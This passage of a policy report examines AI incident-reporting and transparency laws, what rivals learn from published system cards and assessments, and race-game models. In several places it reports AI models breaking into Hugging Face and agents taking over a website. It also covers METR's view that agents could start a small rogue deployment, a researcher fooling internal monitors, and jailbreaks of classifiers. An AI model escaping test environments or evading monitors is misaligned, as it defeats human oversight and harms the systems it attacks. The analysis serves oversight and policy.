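
A company must report an incident even if it has found only a reasonable likelihood that its model was responsible. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, adds a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. California's form requires much less information. The Commission has published a reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report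 is not an admission of wrongdoing.

OpenAI told both the public and the EU's AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). The law of California, OpenAI's home state, arguably didn't require the company to report it. Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the AI Act but warns that future ones may not be.

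The Act may not cover the break-in, because it happened during a test and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. OpenAI had already released one of the two models, which makes the exemption harder to claim for that model. An escape involving only unreleased models would be harder to bring under the Act.

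The other reason is that the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. It covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The code sets deadlines for cybersecurity breaches, but its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions wherever the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a hack with little lasting damage isn't a serious incident.

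OpenAI's record since then is mixed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Commission was then investigating claims that thousands of the company's agents had taken control of a German website in May. The day after the spokesperson's statement, Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) questioned whether the Act had required the report.

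### An American company and a regulator in Brussels

Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities that receive this information to keep it confidential, especially trade secrets and intellectual property, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Under the code's transparency chapter, a request for model documentation must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. These rules protect companies from disclosure by the regulator, but protection from spies depends on how well the regulator secures its files.

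The Office can still use what it learns in confidence. The chairs of the code urged it to draw on its "unique insights" into companies' risk management when talking with other governments, while respecting trade secrets and keeping security risks in mind.

The Act's national security exclusion, Article 2(3), protects Europe's security interests by preserving member states' powers over national security and exempting AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An American laboratory couldn't use it to withhold a report on a commercial model on the grounds that the contents might help China, but the exclusion could cover a system the laboratory built solely for a defence ministry.

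American security concerns can limit disclosure through Measure 7.7 of the code, which allows a signatory to redact its model report where national security laws that bind the company require it. The company's belief that disclosure would harm the United States isn't enough, whereas California allows redactions that a company considers necessary to protect national security. To keep something from the AI Office, the US government would need a binding rule, such as a classification order or an export control that covered the information. The exception applies to any country's national security laws, so a Chinese signatory could rely on China's secrecy laws in the same way.

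This exception for redactions applies only to the model report. Signatories must hand over the framework unredacted, including its forecast, and can redact incident reports only to comply with EU law. If an American law prohibited a company from describing an incident, the company would have to break either that law or its commitment under the code. It would almost certainly break the commitment, because the code is voluntary.

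Companies have also offered or agreed to give Brussels access to models before the law could compel them. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and The Next Web reports that the company agreed in June 2026. A Commission spokesperson had already said that the powers due in August would secure access if necessary, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The approaching deadline may have made Anthropic more willing to agree. IAPP also reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model.

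After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. A fine on an American AI laboratory for withholding information could draw a similar response. The US government might also object to the reporting itself, because the AI Office may receive details about American models that American officials haven't seen.

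## What rivals can learn from the documents published so far

Foreign analysts can read whatever American developers and outside reviewers publish, which in 2026 included system cards, company risk reports, blog posts, independent assessments and a securities filing, but not the confidential reports that developers send to Sacramento or Brussels. An analyst could search the published documents for five kinds of information: whether an unreleased model exists, how capable it is, how fast the company is progressing, how it built its models, and how it guards them. The first three help a rival estimate how far ahead the leader is, and the last two could help it copy a method or plan a theft.

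These disclosures are a drawback of the transparency laws only if the laws caused them. That means checking, for each one, whether a law required it and whether the information would have come out anyway. The answer to the second depends on what companies published before the law required them to, and on what customers, investors and journalists could find out for themselves.

### Unreleased models and what they can do

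On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is more than 240 pages long and was the first the company had published for a model it did not release generally.

Anthropic disclosed in the card that staff began using an early version widely on 24 February. Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, its first such review. For six weeks after 24 February, anyone who judged Anthropic by its products would have seen Claude Opus 4.6, a much weaker model.

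By April the date was no longer new information, but an analyst can combine it with others to estimate how long laboratories usually have a model before they sell it. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months, and Pistillo collects statements about newer models. Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release, and OpenAI mentioned internal use of an unfinished GPT-5.5. This gap seems to range from weeks to months, and that pattern stays useful longer than any single date.

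Accounts of incidents can also reveal that a model exists. OpenAI's July account of the Hugging Face break-in revealed one unreleased model, though California's law arguably didn't require OpenAI to publish it.

The Mythos card contains much more about capability than about timing. Its hacking results include successes and failures:

- On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67.
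- Outside testers ran it through a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No frontier model had completed the simulation before.
- It failed a similar simulation of operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

Testers gave the model a machine-learning research problem with an unpublished solution. It found four of the solution's five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. In a test of designing RNA sequences, the model's average result ranked in the top quarter of specialists from the American job market.

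A score shows a rival what is possible, though not how to achieve it. A government that doubted a general-purpose model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers now has reason to believe it, and perhaps to check its own software. The model's failures also suggest which defences were still holding in April. Anthropic cautioned that the outside testers' results are a lower bound, since the model kept improving up to the limit on how much text they let it process.

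California's SB 53 probably required some of this disclosure, because giving partners the model for security work looks like deployment. But OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023 and Anthropic one for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, before the law took effect. Anthropic also published blog posts about Mythos Preview's hacking ability and the partner programme, which no law required. The model's existence and main abilities would almost certainly have become public without SB 53.

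That could change if competition pushes companies to publish less, because the law would then require them to publish cards they would otherwise have stopped writing.

The widest look at internal models did not come from a law. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR also concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

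The summary describes the agents at all four companies together, so a foreign reader can't tell which company was ahead. It confirms that Google and Meta, as well as the two companies that publish most, had internal models worth studying in this way, but a rival could have guessed that well enough for most purposes.

### How fast progress is

The card's fourfold productivity figure is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic is progressing overall. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more they got done with Mythos Preview than with no AI at all, and averaged answers that varied widely. It then estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly fortyfold, about ten times the reported gain, for the pace of overall progress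 to double.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that conversion. Redwood guesses that speeding up staff's work about fivefold would double progress. If so, a true fourfold gain would put Anthropic close to a doubling, though Anthropic's view was that it was nowhere near one. The two sides may also be measuring different things, since people's sense of being more productive may not match how much faster their work gets done. Specialists haven't resolved this dispute, and a rival would have to do so before acting on the fourfold figure.

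The other staff survey in the card had 18 respondents. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. In May, METR (2026) judged that a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The same doubts apply to the April survey.

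Anthropic's other measure used benchmark results rather than opinion. The company combined scores on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, into a single capability score for each model, then compared how fast those scores rose before and after a chosen date. Depending on which of three dates it chose, the later rise was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as the earlier one. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so the error bars were large. The company attributed the faster rise to specific advances by human researchers. The researchers it interviewed said they had made these advances without much help from the AI models of the time.

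By autumn, AI's share of the speed-up looked larger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study that METR carried out at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other laboratories' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of how it built Mythos Preview.

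METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that, in the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove what "could accelerate other AI developers". Foreign readers can therefore see the conclusion but can't check much of the evidence behind these numbers.

METR's outside review still gave readers a more precise number than Anthropic had. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's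 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Such findings tend to lose their caveats as they spread. AP (2026) opened its story by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, without limiting this to well-defined tasks. A ministry that relies on news summaries may therefore form a more dramatic view of Anthropic's progress than one whose analysts read the assessment.

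Anthropic has also voluntarily published speed figures. On 17 September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story on KSL. The research group Epoch AI developed the scale used for these figures. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

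Anthropic plans to update these measures regularly, which makes them more useful to a rival than a one-time figure. Outsiders may not know exactly what counts as "leading" a piece of work, but if the definition stays the same, they can still track changes between releases.

No transparency law required any of this. Anthropic treats automated research as a threat in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but describes that policy as voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties.

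Companies have other reasons to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside companies. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the essay also argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. A company making that case has a motive to show how fast AI is advancing. It may also be trying to shape future laws, so the prospect of regulation may partly motivate even voluntary disclosures, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

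### The securities filing

One document on Anthropic's speed had a legal basis, in securities law rather than AI transparency law. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September and that each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September". Securities law exists to inform investors, and Anthropic has good reason to tell them how well Claude works because it is both the company's main product and its main tool.

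Rivals learned little from the headline figure, since Dario Amodei had given much the same one by January. The 45-fold figure was more striking, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statements. The Decoder reported that *When AI builds itself* put daily code output in the second quarter at eight times the 2024 level. Unless output rose more than fivefold in one quarter, the two figures measure different things. Code output is also a poor proxy for progress, as more code can mean more waste.

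The filing matters more as a precedent. Once frontier laboratories sell securities to the public, investors can demand information about internal models beyond what any AI law requires companies to publish, and lawyers will check these disclosures more carefully than a blog post. Rivals could still learn from them even if a legislature narrowed the transparency laws to keep information from rivals.

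### How the models were built

Rivals would gain most from learning how a leading model was made, and companies publish very little about it. Anthropic's description of training in the Mythos card could have come from any competitor. It lists public web data, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The company withheld details of the human research advances behind the jump in capability because they were "research-sensitive", though it gave outside reviewers more.

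The documents do reveal small technical details. Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes on internal tasks to show its weaknesses. In one, the model wrote a tutorial on adapting chip optimizations to different hardware, and Anthropic blacked out what its production models use. Another shows that an in-house tool marks points one, two, four and eight messages back from the end of a conversation so that the system can reuse earlier computation. An engineer at a rival company might find this mildly interesting, but could easily have thought of it.

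Leaks have sometimes revealed more than the published documents. Leaked information indicated that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, called Capybara, that was larger than the Opus line. If so, part of the jump in capability came from scale, and knowing that would help a rival more than anything in the system card's passage on training.

METR's cross-company work contains the best example of a design fact that also matters for safety. Today's leading models work through hard problems in a written "chain of thought", which monitors can read. METR reported that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It considered this crucial because monitoring would be much harder if the models could. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

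A rival learns from this that in early 2026 the leading developers had not moved to a design with hidden reasoning, at least not in their best models. That might keep it from trying to match an advance they had not made. The public also needs this information because it affects whether anybody can supervise these systems. METR could hardly have removed it without removing much of the argument that monitoring works.

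Companies also give hints about how they use AI to build AI. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. They consider such high-level descriptions low-risk. That seems right, since a rival with coding agents would try them on its training runs anyway.

No transparency law makes companies publish their training methods. Companies keep these methods secret because domestic competitors want them as much as foreign ones do, so commercial self-interest provides most of the protection that a security rule would. It doesn't protect estimates of speed and capability. A company loses little if the world believes it is far ahead, and may gain customers and investors, even where its government would prefer a foreign rival not to know.

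### How the models are guarded

Companies have published more about their safeguards than about their training methods, and safeguards are also where the transparency laws require the most disclosure. But the frameworks that California requires describe only general methods, and companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

The specific details come mainly from system cards. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic described classifiers that watch for three categories of hacking, from clearly prohibited uses such as developing computer worms to everyday tasks with some potential for harm. It said it was not blocking partners' requests when the classifiers flagged them, so that trusted defenders could work freely. A spy could infer that somebody who took over a partner's account would be monitored but not automatically blocked. This is perhaps the detail in the card most useful to an attacker.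 Software companies and the public also learned from it what rules governed the most capable hacking model Anthropic had released.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, alongside the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's system card explains that when Fable 5's classifiers detect hacking requests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers them. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as exploit development. A reader can work out that classifiers block access to the stronger ability, and how much an attacker might gain by getting past them. But any paying customer could probably have discovered the switch by sending Fable 5 a few hacking questions.

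Public findings about internal monitoring are more sensitive, because outsiders can't test it. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitors from inside the company managed to disable or fool them with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they could with an AI model's reasoning, and concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. That conclusion doesn't apply to a foreign service's human agent inside the company, who can plan without writing anything down. The summary doesn't explain how the researcher did it, so the service would learn that the monitors were beatable but would have to work out how to beat them.

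In a September post, Anthropic said that it screens every action before its agents carry it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. That comes to over 21,000 blocked decisions. Without knowing what the agents were trying to do, neither a rival nor anyone else can tell whether the low rate reflects careful agents or lax screening.

Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI has also described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. According to the same Reuters story, OpenAI said the day before Anthropic's post that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorized AI behaviour, and it released six. It publishes these reports voluntarily.

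Both companies have kept the most dangerous details private. They gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found ways round them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard across many topics). The companies used the results to strengthen the systems. Publishing those weaknesses before fixing them would have helped attackers without improving the repairs.

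### Chinese readers

Chinese readers get this material quickly. At 08:21 Beijing time on 18 September, about two hours after KSL posted the Reuters story, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面) published *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026). The three-sentence article gave the 26% figure, the share of work in which Claude at least collaborated, and the fact that Claude was fully autonomous in none of it, all of which were in Anthropic's announcement. Chinese business readers could therefore read the number that morning, as a company should expect when it publishes something online.

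Yicai's article on the EU and the Hugging Face break-in is also journalism, and neither piece describes anyone in China using the information to build or steal anything.

An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carries more weight. "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", published in November 2026, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence", Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The warning fits the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer and autumn, but it fits the newspaper coverage equally well, so it is weak evidence that party theorists study system cards. If American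 disclosures did influence the essay, they seem to have taught its readers something about the danger but no techniques.

Evidence that rivals had gained from the documents might be a Chinese laboratory adopting a method that had appeared only in an American card, or an official plan citing a disclosed figure as its reason for spending more. The news items contain no such evidence. This is only modestly reassuring, because a laboratory that copied a technique would have little reason to credit its source, and an intelligence service would have none. A better reason to think the gain is small is that the documents contain few methods to copy.

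The table's ratings are based on what companies and reviewers have published so far. If California or New York required more detailed frameworks, the ratings for safeguards would rise first.

| Kind of information | Where rivals can read it | Did a transparency law compel it? | Likely value to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model exists | System cards, company statements about incidents, outside assessments, leaks | Mostly no. California probably required some public report on Mythos Preview once partners had it, and state lists of registered developers start only in 2027 | Low to moderate. It usually arrives weeks or months late, but it shows how far internal models run ahead of products |
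| How capable it is | System cards, launch posts, outside assessments, and the product itself after release | Partly. California requires a summary of catastrophic-risk results at release, and companies publish far more | Moderate. It shows what is possible and which defences held, with no recipe |
| How fast progress is | Anthropic's regular measures, METR's November assessment, the securities filing | No. Securities law lay behind the filing | Moderate to high for a government estimating the leader's position, though the figures are noisy; close to nothing for an engineer |
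| How the company built it | Scattered details in cards and assessments, and leaks | No | Low as published. Full details would be the most valuable of all, and companies withhold them from everyone |
| How the company guards it | Published frameworks, system cards, outside tests of monitors | Yes for general methods, no for most specifics | Low for general methods. Moderate for specifics, such as which requests a company monitors without blocking |

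## How a rival's behaviour changes when it learns more

The documents companies have published so far reveal more about how far ahead American developers are than about how they got there. The effect of publishing therefore depends largely on how a rival responds to a better estimate of that lead. It might speed up, slow down, carry on as before or try to sabotage the leader. Game theorists have modelled such races, and forecasters have argued about the same question informally. No government is known to have changed its plans because of an AI safety report, so these models and arguments can show what follows from an assumption about a rival but not whether a real rival fits it.

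### Three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team randomly receives a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.4, for example, a team considers a competitor's victory 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

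Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice, under three conditions:

- **No information.** Teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks.
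- **Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team wins, with a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The public-information formula comes from the second team's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety below the leader's level, s, by the size of the lead, Δ. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. The narrower the lead, the lower this level is.

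For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, AI development is always safest when no laboratory knows how capable it or its rivals are. This result gets most of the attention, but it has little bearing on transparency laws, because laboratories already know how good their own AI systems are and no law could change that. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the real situation was close to ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but developers now test their systems on hundreds of benchmarks.

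In the model, whether private or public information is better depends on the teams and the race. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, the winner cuts corners whenever the second team is close. Public information is therefore worse when the teams are bitter enemies and ability mostly decides the race, but it can be better when they are less hostile and cutting corners easily makes up for a lack of ability.

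Enmity can also change. Bova and colleagues show that if every team pledges part of its winnings to causes they all value, each team minds losing less and the winner can take more safety precautions, even when all the teams know each other's capabilities.

### When small leads decide the race

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states for a powerful and dangerous military technology. Capability, safety and enmity work as in the 2013 model. A state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and state 1's chance of winning is exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

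The parameter m sets how decisive the race is. When m is 0, both states are equally likely to win, whatever their performance. A state with a lead of 0.5 in performance wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Disaster usually becomes more likely as the race becomes more decisive, because cutting safety then does more to improve a state's odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, since the weaker one has little to gain from taking risks, but states that discover they are closely matched cut safety sharply. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low, and the second when it is high. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information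 at a decisiveness of about 6.

Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when a new technology is a new version of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on the race.

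On that account, publication becomes more dangerous as AI development becomes more predictable. A rival that learns it is slightly behind knows to add computing power if that reliably produces better models, but the information is less useful if progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

### A rival 3 or 18 months behind

The numbers in this example are invented. A Chinese laboratory trails an American one by either 3 months or 18, and it considers the two equally likely. It could cut four months of safety testing, which would put it in front if the gap is 3 months but not if it is 18. Cutting the tests would also create a 20% chance of a disaster that ruins both sides, whether or not the Chinese laboratory finishes first, because it will use its system either way. It values a safe win at 100 and a disaster at 0. The American laboratory has a safe system and doesn't react.

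Suppose losing to the American system is worth 50 to the Chinese laboratory. Cutting the tests gives it an expected 80 if the gap is 3 months (an 80% chance of 100) and 40 if the gap is 18 months (an 80% chance of 50), for an average of 60. Keeping the tests gives it 50, so it cuts them. If a disclosure reveals the gap, the laboratory still cuts its tests when the gap is 3 months but keeps them when it is 18 months, because 40 is less than 50. The average chance of disaster falls from 20% to 10%.

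The table repeats the calculation for two other attitudes to losing. Each cell gives the value of cutting the tests, then the value of keeping them.

| Value of losing | Gap unknown | Gap known to be 3 months | Gap known to be 18 months | Average chance of disaster, before and after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Cuts (60, 50) | Cuts (80, 50) | Keeps (40, 50) | 20%, then 10% |
| 70 | Keeps (68, 70) | Cuts (80, 70) | Keeps (56, 70) | 0%, then 10% |
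| −20 | Cuts (32, −20) | Cuts (80, −20) | Cuts (−16, −20) | 20%, then 20% |

The same disclosure halves the danger if the laboratory values losing at 50, creates danger if it values losing at 70, and changes nothing if it considers losing worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that last attitude but don't include it in their model. The effect also depends on the laboratory's earlier beliefs. A laboratory that values losing at 70 would have cut its tests before any disclosure if it had thought a 3-month gap 60% likely instead of 50%.

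The example leaves out the leader's response. In both published models, a leader that knows its rival is close also cuts safety, which makes news of a small gap more dangerous. Both models also assume that when information is public, each side learns about the other. But a law that binds American developers gives Chinese officials a better view of American progress without giving American officials a better view of Chinese progress. There is little formal work on this kind of uncertainty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when countries would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, lists uncertainty about who is ahead as something future models should add.

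### Hidden progress and mutual restraint

In these models, each side chooses once. Real competitors can watch each other and slow down together. Secrecy makes this harder, an effect the models leave out.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than all-out development. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each may be willing to keep to the pace of safety research if the other does.

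A firm whose progress becomes visible only when it releases a model can race in secret on internal models during the delay before release, L. By the time its competitor notices, the firm has a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If the delay is six months and g is one half, the lead is three months of work at top speed, which the competitor may never make up.

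Suppose the risk of disaster is a constant rate λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. Let α measure how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β how fast they shrink with its competitor's. The length of the delay then matters only at intermediate levels of risk:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race whatever the delay.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they can keep pace with safety only if the delay is short enough.
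- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can keep pace at any delay.

Racing can still happen at every delay, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by embedding an outside evaluator such as METR. They wrote about firms but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

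*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, is less encouraging about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops developing can't start again. If firms are slow to detect that a competitor has stopped, both may race until disaster. Quick detection helps, but it also tempts each firm to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in transparency can therefore rule out an outcome in which both stop at once, and it takes a larger improvement to restore it. When they trust each other very little, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.

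The American state laws bind only one side, and they provide little of the transparency that helps in these models. California's public report comes only at the end of the delay, and the earlier summaries are confidential, so they can't reassure a foreign competitor.

### Would rivals race anyway?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to think that openness about advanced AI would intensify the race and let whoever cut the most corners win. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explains why he changed his mind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whether or not companies announce their progress, and he expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American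 public doesn't.

Kokotajlo compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its leaders kept it secret from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union. He notes that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. He thinks publishing a company's internal capabilities and its safety arguments would mostly tell China things that it already knows or that wouldn't speed up its AI development, while letting far more people check whether the company's systems are safe. He would still keep the models' weights secret, and he says he isn't confident in the argument.

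The argument that transparency laws won't change a rival's behaviour depends on rivals already working as hard as they can and on their spies already knowing what the laws would reveal. The historical evidence for both claims is mixed.

The American response to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, is evidence against the claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower had made the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority. He raised its priority after Sputnik, and the first American satellite went up four months after the Soviet one. By the mid-1960s NASA was receiving more than 4% of the federal budget. A government already racing as hard as it could would not have been able to increase its effort this much. China may be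 different, especially if its laboratories are short of chips and can't get more, but a government can still move chips and engineers from other work if it becomes alarmed enough.

A sudden change in how a company uses its computing power could alarm a rival. If a company moved much of its capacity from customers to internal research, a rival might conclude that the company expected its models to speed up their own development. Charnock and colleagues would keep some figures on computing power from the public for this reason. Kokotajlo's argument counters this concern only if the rival is already racing as fast as it can or has learned of the change from its spies. Otherwise the concern is sound, but it applies to a narrow set of facts, which a company could withhold while publishing its test results.

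The claim about spies is stronger, at least for large projects. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would be very hard to hide, because other countries could monitor its energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers. These signs would reveal the project's size, but a foreign intelligence service would need access to the company's people or networks to learn how well its models perform.

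Secrecy has also worked. South Africa began a hidden nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and had built six weapons by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to embargo nuclear fuel but, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the outside world didn't realize how far the programme had advanced. They also cite an estimate that spying on the Manhattan Project probably saved the Soviet bomb programme a year or two. This evidence supports Kokotajlo's decision to protect weights, but it also means the nuclear comparison can't justify publishing technical detail.

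Another objection, which Kokotajlo's argument about spies doesn't answer, concerns competitors at home. American companies don't have an intelligence service, so they may not already know that a competitor's internal model has reached some level of ability. Learning this could show them that a line of research works and help them raise money to pursue it. Developers of open-weight models would gain in the same way, and anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, could then download the models they built.

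How much a rival gains depends on what companies disclose. Kokotajlo suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models that companies still use only internally. That would expose much more than a table of scores, because people with access can study a model's answers and perhaps train other models on them. Employees who change jobs and investors who talk to several laboratories already spread some news about scores. A closer race at home does harm only if it makes companies spend less on safety, and wider attention from officials and scientists might make them spend more. The objection to disclosure is strong against broad access to internal models and fairly weak against publishing scores, and California's law requires neither.

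### Rivals who fear too much

The danger discussed so far is that a rival learns it is behind and hurries. A rival that already believes it is further behind than it is may hurry without any disclosure, and an honest account could calm it.

Albert Einstein urged the American government to study the atomic bomb and later regretted it. He told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

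In the 1950s the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But the American build-up continued even after the United States learned that it led ten to one, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

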